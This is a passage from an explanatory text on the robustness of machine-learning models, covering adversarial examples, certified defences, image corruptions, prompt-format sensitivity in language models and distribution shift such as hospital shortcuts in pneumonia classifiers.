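Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a plain weighted sum is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a classifier like the Perceptron reads 1,000 pixel values, and its coefficients, or weights, have an average size of 0.1. The experimenter moves every pixel by 0.05, choosing up or down so that each move lowers the score. The total effect is

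0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5

An image that scored 3, and so counted as a cat, now scores −2 and counts as a dog, although no pixel's value has changed by more than 0.05.

If she tosses a coin for the direction of each move instead, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the score typically changes by 0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.16. Such noise almost certainly won't flip the image that scored 3, because that would take a change about nineteen times as large. The total change from harmful moves grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical change from random moves grows only with the square root of that number. For an image with a million pixels, the harmful moves would change the score by 5,000 and the random ones typically by 5.

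Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks, though not plain weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same trick to work. They calculated whether brightening each pixel would raise the loss, then brightened or darkened every pixel by the same amount, choosing the direction that would raise it. With changes of 0.25, which leave handwritten digits readable, one network misread 89.4% of them. Its average confidence on these images was 97.6%, so a user who relied on stated confidence would have had no warning.

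*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind this account. In many networks, the output is exactly linear within a small region of the input space and changes slope at the region's border. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its altered copy would lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie in different regions, and that the path towards the altered copy is markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation, but the output can still rise steadily along a path made of many short linear pieces, so the idea that many small effects add up may still be approximately right.

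Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Photographs of cats may contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that are in fact correlated with cats. A network will use these patterns, which the paper calls non-robust features, because they help it predict the label, and a slight change to the image can erase or reverse them.

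In their main experiment, researchers slightly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They built a whole training set this way, choosing the new labels at random so that what a person sees in a picture was no guide to its label. A new network trained only on these pictures, which looked mislabelled, still did well on ordinary photographs. It could only have learned from the faint alterations, so these must carry information about real cats and dogs. In a second experiment, the researchers removed such faint patterns from the training images. Networks trained on the result were less vulnerable to slight alterations but also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

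If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network has learned exactly what training rewards. A non-robust feature keeps working on new photographs from the same source, unlike a shortcut that fails on images from another hospital. But people think some changes to the input should not affect the output, and ordinary training does not take this into account.

The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one network's coefficients. Bugs should presumably carry over to other networks less often. The range that Szegedy and colleagues found, from 2% to 87%, would fit a mixture of the two, though it may also reflect that some of their classifiers needed larger alterations than others.

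The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), suggests that some of these features are artefacts, like lens flare. A working camera produces flare when light reflects inside the lens, and anyone who knows this can ignore the flare or use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner also compares the features to the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers build a sharp step out of smooth waves, the result overshoots at the edge by about 9% of the step's height, however many waves they add. The overshoot looks like an error, but mathematicians can calculate it exactly. Buckner argues that deep learning needs a similar theory, so that researchers can tell which artefacts to discard and which to use. He also describes a study in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels machines would give to many adversarial images, so people can pick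 up at least some of what the networks respond to.

These accounts can all be true of different examples. They matter for control because they differ on how easily the fragility could be fixed. An engineer can hope to train away one network's blind spots without losing much accuracy, but removing features that carry real information should make the network less accurate.

### Training on altered images

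The obvious remedy is to include adversarial examples in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a procedure called adversarial training, which continually generates new examples against the network's current state. The error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training digits instead left the error on altered digits between 86% and 90%, as expected if random effects cancel. On this easy task, adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

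Later researchers published many defences, but it was hard to tell which worked. A defence can look good because the search for harmful changes was weak. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four search methods. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications.

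A popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each colour value can be changed by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In late 2020, a network with ordinary training classified 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 0.00% of the altered ones. The best network with a defence classified 65.87% of the altered photographs correctly, while four published defences scored under 2%.

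*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of all 186 defended networks on the leaderboard. It reports that the best figure had risen to 75.28% by July 2026, though the averages are much lower.

| Photographs | Permitted change per colour value | Networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
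| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Bunzel is mainly concerned with how much accuracy defended networks lose on unaltered images. The best defended CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of these images correctly and the best undefended one 99.5%, so the defended network makes almost thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of this difference comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel compared each defended network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average gap on CIFAR-10 shrank from 12.0 points to 7.6. Only two defended networks on the whole leaderboard did better than their undefended counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, one would expect such a widespread loss.

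Measured robust accuracy can be too high, because AutoAttack may have missed a harmful change that a better search would find. It can also be too low, because a permitted change sometimes alters what the picture shows. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness rises with the size of the network and of the data set but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. The original label is no longer correct for those images, so a network's failure to give it is not evidence of fragility.

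### A guarantee for one photograph

A search can miss a harmful change, and the exact methods that could rule one out need too much computation for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this problem by changing the classifier. They add fresh random noise to each of many copies of a photograph, run the classifier on every copy, and take the most common answer as the output. The procedure works with a network of any size or design.

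Suppose there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the photograph shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.64.

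The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph. In the worst case, a flat border cuts through the cloud 1.28 standard deviations from its centre, with the 90% that count as cats on one side. If an attacker moves the photograph 0.3 straight towards this border, the cloud moves with it by 0.6 standard deviations. The border is then 0.68 standard deviations from the centre, and 75% of the copies still count as cats. The vote is tied only when the photograph has moved by 0.64. Cohen and colleagues prove that every other classifier with the same p does at least as well as this one. With more than two classes, they also use the runner-up's share p₂, and the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

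Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from a sample of copies. If the network classifies 900 out of 1,000 copies as cats, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The lower bound on p is then 85.7%, which reduces the radius to about 0.53.

This guarantee applies to an individual output and assumes nothing about the distribution of photographs, but it comes with lower accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of photographs, using a classifier that got 67% of unaltered photographs right. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

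The certified length of 0.64 is also small for a whole photograph. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a length of 0.64 allows each to move by less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by the 4 steps permitted in the leaderboard's ImageNet test gives a length of about 6, which the certificate does not cover.

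The measure does not suit other changes, such as rotation. Turning a photograph by a few degrees barely affects what a person sees, but it can change most of the pixel values by a lot. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that this kind of noise can certify only a round region, and that researchers have tried other kinds to get other shapes. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. If the classifier calls a cat a dog in 90% of the noisy copies, the certificate is for the wrong answer.

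### Noise, blur and fog

Most photographs that networks misclassify in ordinary use have not been altered by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test for such errors called ImageNet-C. A program adds noise, blur, artificial fog and other damage to the ImageNet photographs, in 75 versions altogether. Although the later ResNet networks were more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any difference in relative robustness, meaning how much accuracy the networks lost when the photographs were damaged.

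Resistance to one kind of change is weak evidence of resistance to another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to changes found by search. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still helped substantially against ordinary disturbances.

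Even a corruption test does not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because that depends on how often each kind of damage occurs. Suppose a classifier on a harbour camera is wrong about 4% of ships in clear weather and 30% in fog. Where there is fog 5% of the time, its overall error is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

Where there is fog 40% of the time, the overall error rate is 14.4%. The test can supply the 30% error rate in fog, provided that artificial fog resembles the real thing, but the frequency of fog has to come from weather records. The 30% may itself be too pessimistic. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who object that tests like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications, because they treat the system as having no prior knowledge of the damage even when it meets the same kind repeatedly. Real fog lasts for hours, so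 a system could adjust to it.

Worst-case results are an even poorer guide to the error rate in use. They show that some small change to a photograph causes an error, but in the example with 1,000 pixels, random noise would practically never produce that change. A system with a robust accuracy of 0% can therefore work well for years. The worst case matters more when somebody has a motive to search for it. Spammers, for example, choose messages that will get past a filter, so worst-case errors can become the usual ones.

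### Changing the layout of a prompt

Experiments on language models alter the input text while preserving its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues reword the tasks they give to AI agents. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting. They wrote a grammar that generates variants of a prompt and applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The variants can introduce the parts of a prompt as "Passage:" and "Answer:" or as "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER", put them on one line or two, and label the options with letters or Roman numerals.

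Researchers tried ten random prompt layouts for each task and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Using larger models or adding more worked examples to the prompt did not remove the effect. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single layout could be recommended for all of them. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least 2 points with a different layout.

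The spread between the best and worst of ten layouts shows how much can depend on layout, but a user who picks one layout will usually see a smaller difference. Trying more layouts can widen this spread but cannot narrow it.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, object that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One common method ignores the model's written response and checks which of the permitted answers the model rates as most probable. Another looks for an exact string, so it marks "the second option" wrong if the answer key lists "B". Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and scored the results both with such methods and with another language model that judged whether a response meant the same as the correct answer.

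With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising their average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the rigid method already recognised equivalent answers well, the two methods gave similar results.

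The results from Hua and colleagues are strong evidence that scoring exaggerated the effect, and Sclar and colleagues used the kind of scoring methods they criticise. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models on other tasks, so their results do not settle how much of the earlier spread was real. Accepting answers only in a fixed format is also common outside the laboratory. If a company's software accepts only "B", a change of template that makes the model write "the second option" will break the system, even if a lenient judge would have accepted that answer.

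Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates; for the rest, the template's wording affected whether the answer was right. On a set of very hard science questions, only 52% were consistent in this way. The average score barely moves because answers that become wrong are largely offset by others that become right. One can therefore predict such a model's score on a large test quite well without knowing whether rewording a particular question will change the answer.

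### Changing the numbers in a problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the method to arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Filling the blanks 50 times gave 50 versions of the 100-problem set, and each problem required the same reasoning steps in every version. They tested 25 models.

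Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Most models scored lower on the new sets than on the original problems, perhaps because some of the originals had been in the training data. The best models lost little. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%, and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that the original 100 problems are themselves only a small sample and that the statistical test has to allow for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the decline is not statistically significant under that paper's assumptions.

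They also stressed that scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 3 points and a gap of more than 12 points between its best and worst sets. Chance alone would typically produce a wider spread. If a pupil had a 79% chance of solving each problem, whatever numbers it contained, his scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of 50 sets would typically beat the worst by about 18.

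Mirzadeh and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next word, so the differences in score came from the changed names and numbers rather than from chance. If the model's success depended only on the type of problem, all 50 sets would have produced the same score. It must therefore have solved some problems with one set of numbers and failed them with another.

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding irrelevant clauses to maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their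 training data rather than reasoning.

A reader might assume that the small kiwis were mentioned because their size mattered to the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this possibility with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A language model wrote 945 distracting clauses, which lowered accuracy about as much as the original ones had. A second model then removed every clause that a reasonable person might take into account, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets had been reviewed and were worth two points instead of three. With the remaining 117 clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no fall.

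Both studies tested GPT-4o, so better models cannot fully explain the difference in results. At least part of the 2024 result seems to come from clauses that changed what the question appeared to ask, much as some altered photographs fool people too. But with only 117 problems and an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the test could have missed a small effect. The two models that checked the clauses also disagreed about many of them, one keeping 12% and the other 36%, though accuracy did not clearly drop on either selection.

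Ambiguity does not explain every failure, however. In one of the original problems, a boy buys school supplies at prices described as applying "now", and an added clause says the supplies were 10% cheaper last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their set of altered problems, so other researchers cannot count how many were ambiguous, like the one about kiwis.

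## Experiments that test a model on data collected elsewhere

Experiments that alter photographs or prompts test only changes the experimenter thought of, but a model in use also encounters others. To look for these, an experimenter can train a model on data from one source and measure its accuracy on data from another, such as a second hospital, a different camera or a newly collected set of photographs. The new data isn't designed to fool the model, but someone has to label it, and two sources usually differ in many ways at once, so it can be hard to say why accuracy fell.

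### Collecting the same test set twice

In the mildest version of the experiment, researchers repeat the process used to collect an existing test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took new images from the original sources (the photo-sharing site Flickr, for ImageNet) and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, at least ten paid online workers judged whether each candidate image showed the intended object. The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

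All the classifiers did worse on the new images.

| Classifier | Accuracy, old test set | Accuracy, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, an early deep network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance cannot explain this, since with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. The newest classifiers tended to lose the least, whereas overfitting to the test set should have made them lose the most, because researchers had spent almost ten years choosing classifiers by their scores on the same images. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting might have lowered every classifier's new score by the same amount, which their comparison could not detect, but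 they think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes three new ImageNet test sets drawn from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. On the set that matched the rate at which crowd workers had selected the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. On the set made up of the ten images per class that workers had selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. The choice among correctly labelled pictures therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best of the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

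Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a mistake in the matching. They compare it to flipping every coin in two piles ten times, where one pile has only two-headed coins and the other only fair ones. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times and be wrongly matched with the two-headed coins. Similarly, ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is. The Flickr pool probably held more unclear images than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs, so a new image was more likely to have scored high by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Of the 11.7 points that Engstrom and colleagues had set out to explain, only about 3.6 remained after correction.

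The networks were therefore less fragile than they first seemed, since much of the drop in accuracy came from images that people also found less clear. The mistake is still a warning, because even a careful team trying to copy a distribution failed without noticing, and a hospital that installs a classifier doesn't try to match its patients to the training data.

### How a pneumonia classifier came to use the hospital

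For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the first two sources and scored them by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

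| Trained on X-rays from | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a pooled test set of new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on data from both reached an AUC of 0.931, well above its AUC at either hospital alone. It could do this because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. The pooled AUC compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and in about 73% of these pairs the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those right. With half credit for ties within each hospital, its AUC is about 0.86, even though it ignores the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such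 a program.

Networks can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

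A rule that relies on such a link is called a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as actual use. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes them as rules that rely on spurious correlations. Machine-learning researchers often call a correlation spurious if it holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Training rewards anything that reduces the loss, and a token in the corner may be easier to learn than a shadow on a lung. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites evidence that models tend to pick the simplest of several equally informative spurious cues.

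To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
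| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better a network did on the pooled test, which used data from the hospitals it was trained on, the worse it did on data from Indiana, where it had not been trained. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each Indiana figure is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. The gap between the two columns is statistically significant in every row except the first.

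The natural comparisons are less clear. The two networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at home. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from their reports also counted an X-ray as positive even when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. "Pneumonia" therefore meant something slightly different there, which is concept shift. The network trained on both hospitals lost the most on moving to Indiana but still had the highest AUC there, though the margins of error overlap. An Indiana hospital choosing between the three should compare their AUCs in Indiana rather than how far each one fell.

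An external test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the new data, and some shortcuts still work at other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays that show the condition often show the tube too. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

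### Equal scores from different rules

Suppose one network detects pneumonia from the lungs, another relies partly on the token, and both correctly classify 90% of the held-out X-rays from the training hospitals. Further tests on X-rays from those hospitals would give no reason to prefer the first network, although the two may perform very differently in Indiana. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020. They found that networks with equal test scores could perform differently under shift even if they differed only in their random seed. The seed is the number that determines the random elements of training, such as the starting values of the coefficients.

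The engineer in such a case has done nothing wrong by ordinary standards. Several rules fit her data and pass her test, and the random seed determines which one the network learns. Balcan and colleagues' learner abstains when the rules that fit the data disagree about a case, but ordinary training returns a single network that answers every case. She can roughly gauge the problem by training five networks with different seeds and comparing their answers on data from elsewhere. If they disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but even networks that agree may all be using the same token.

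### Accuracy on the line

One could conclude that a score from one place is no guide to accuracy in another. The new ImageNet test points the other way, because the classifiers kept almost the same order on it, and their accuracies followed a simple formula:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The fitted line gives 66.7% on the new test for the network ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old one. Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%, but ResNet-152 was one of the networks they used to fit the line.

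In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations of this kind across many models and shifts. Some of their data came from *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten data sets with naturally occurring shifts. It includes tumour slides from different hospitals, pictures from different wildlife cameras, and satellite images from different places and years. The relation held for classifying land use in satellite images and animals in wildlife pictures, whatever the network design, amount of training data or length of training. It was also more precise than one would expect from domain adaptation theory, such as Ben-David's bound.

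Recht and colleagues got a better fit by converting each accuracy a to Φ⁻¹(a), the point on the normal curve that Cohen and colleagues used for their certificates. On this scale the best ImageNet classifier fell by 0.36, AlexNet by 0.31, and a method from before the era of deep networks by 0.32. They suggest a simple model that would produce such a pattern. Every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

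Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

This is a straight line in s for any test set, so plotting the converted accuracies on two test sets against each other also gives a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally spread out, every classifier's converted accuracy falls by the same amount. Recht and colleagues warn against treating the model as the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, which fails once some of them use shortcuts that others ignore. For example, a cow on a beach is hard for a classifier that relies on grass but easy for one that relies on the animal itself.

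To use a line of this kind, an engineer normally needs to test several models on labelled data from the new place. Baek and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other tend to lie on nearly the same line. An engineer can therefore estimate the line from agreement rates, which don't require labels.

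Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks A and B give the same answer for 80% of the old images and 64% of the new ones. C and D agree on 90% of the old and 76% of the new. The line through these two points has a slope of 12/10 = 1.2 and an offset of 64 − 1.2 × 80 = −32. A fifth network is right about 85% of the old images, for which labels exist. Its estimated accuracy on the new images is

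1.2 × 85 − 32 = 70%

The method estimates only average accuracy. A straight line fitted to percentages also gives impossible values at the extremes. It would predict −8% on the new images for a network that scores 20% on the old ones, which is another reason to convert the figures first. More seriously, the method assumes that agreement falls when accuracy falls. Networks that share a shortcut could keep agreeing on data where it misleads them all, and the estimate would then be far too high. *ODP-Bench* (2025) notes that earlier work on predicting accuracy under shift had mostly used ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as training data, and it assembles 29 data sets for a broader test.

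### Where the line weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations on some of the artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, the tumour slides in *WILDS*. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates an extreme case. The right answer depends on an object's shape, but colour also matches the answer in a share p of training cases and only 1 − p of test cases. A classifier that uses shape alone is right about 85% of the time on both. As p rises to 0.98, the accuracy of classifiers trained in the ordinary way climbs towards 99% on the training data and drops to 14% on the test data.

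*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney and colleagues, 2022) raises a practical concern about how researchers select classifiers. They commonly use scores on the original data distribution to decide which models to keep and study. When higher scores on that distribution go with lower scores on data collected elsewhere, choosing the top scorer means choosing the model that does worst on the new data. Researchers then discard the models that would do best there, so they never see the inverse relation.

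*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant "nuisance" features, can cause a reversal even without a cue as obvious as colour. It also proves, for linear classifiers, when this leads to large errors. To reproduce a wrong label, a classifier has to give weight to some irrelevant detail of the example. That weight may do little harm until the detail starts to vary in a new way.

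These cases might be rare. Most benchmarks show a line, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found little need for special precautions. They compared nine training methods on seven collections of data from multiple sources, and plain training, carefully carried out, did as well as methods that researchers had designed for new environments. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think the benchmarks are at fault:

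1. If a benchmark's new data turn a shortcut into a handicap, models that rely on the shortcut gain accuracy on the old data and lose it on the new.
2. Accuracies on such a benchmark therefore do not lie on a rising line.
3. On most of the popular benchmarks, they do.
4. So most popular benchmarks do not test whether a model depends on harmful shortcuts.

This would also explain Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result, since methods for removing shortcuts gain nothing where the shortcuts still work. The argument is convincing about what a good score on these benchmarks proves, but it doesn't establish how often shortcuts become harmful in practice. The data in *WILDS* come from real hospitals and forests, so if reversals are rare there, they may be rare in the world too.

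A second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), addresses that reply. It searches standard benchmarks for groups of new examples on which the models with the best original scores do worst, and finds coherent groups, some covering more than half of the new data. An overall average can hide these groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the new pictures were taken in daylight and half at night. One model is right on 70% of the daylight pictures and 60% of the night pictures, and a model with a higher original score is right on 94% and 50%. The second model's average is higher, at 72% compared with 65%, but its accuracy at night is ten points lower.

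A search through thousands of examples may find a reversal by luck, so it matters whether the groups make sense. In Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues' wildlife example, models are trained on pictures from three camera locations and tested on pictures from a fourth, and the difficult pictures include half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots. This group is not simply the pictures that most models get wrong, for which the correlation is close to zero. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical case from the same work, in which chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs). The line can therefore hold for the average patient but mislead a doctor about a recognisable group.

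The researchers draw different practical lessons. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), by the team behind the first paper, advises developers to prefer benchmarks without a line. Those benchmarks are suited to testing whether a model can withstand a broken shortcut, but measuring how often shortcuts break requires data that nobody selected for that test.

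### Does more training data help, or make the test less new?

A popular remedy for all these failures is to train on so much varied data that no shortcut works on all of it. This approach gained support in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. CLIP lost far less accuracy than earlier networks on sketches and other unusual versions of ImageNet pictures.

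But the web is full of sketches, and a network that has seen many drawings of cats and then recognises another has passed something closer to an ordinary held-out test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that a test of generalisation needs an unseen domain. Researchers often start from a network already trained on a large collection, and that earlier training can leak information about the test. Zech and colleagues' networks also started from ImageNet, but it probably didn't teach them about pneumonia.

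A shop can use the network to sort sketches without knowing why it can do so, but someone who has to predict its behaviour in conditions new to both her and the network needs to know the reason. If the developer keeps the training data secret, she cannot tell which conditions are new to the network.

The kind of variety in the training data matters more than the amount. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes experiments with coloured digits, in which colour is a strong clue to the answer in the training sets but the relationship is reversed in one test set. Adding a training set in which colour was a weaker clue in the usual direction left accuracy on the reversed set far below the typical level. Adding one in which the relationship was reversed greatly narrowed the gap. In the pneumonia study, adding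 a second hospital with a different rate of disease let the network use the hospital as a new shortcut.

Shortcuts still mislead current vision-language models, which take in pictures or video together with text, even though these models have trained on very large collections. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to help find multiple-choice questions on which shortcuts mislead models, and then checked the suspected cues with counterfactual versions. The paper acknowledges that this selection may favour shortcuts close to GPT-4o's own training data. Because the questions were selected for model failures, they also cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur in use.

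*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight models on three benchmarks. It scores how well the steps of a model's reasoning match what the images show. Whenever two models were within one point of each other in accuracy, the one with the higher score lost 4 to 7% less accuracy on new data. The score still predicted how much accuracy models kept when all of them had about seven billion parameters, so size cannot explain the whole difference.

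These models differ in design and training data as well as seed, so the result is weaker evidence of underspecification than D'Amour's. The paper's main correlation, 0.83, is calculated from 24 points, but these come from only eight models, each counted three times. If the correlation holds for more models, a buyer choosing between two with equal accuracy could learn something about their behaviour on data collected elsewhere by checking whether their steps describe what is in the picture.

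## Experiments that run the same system again

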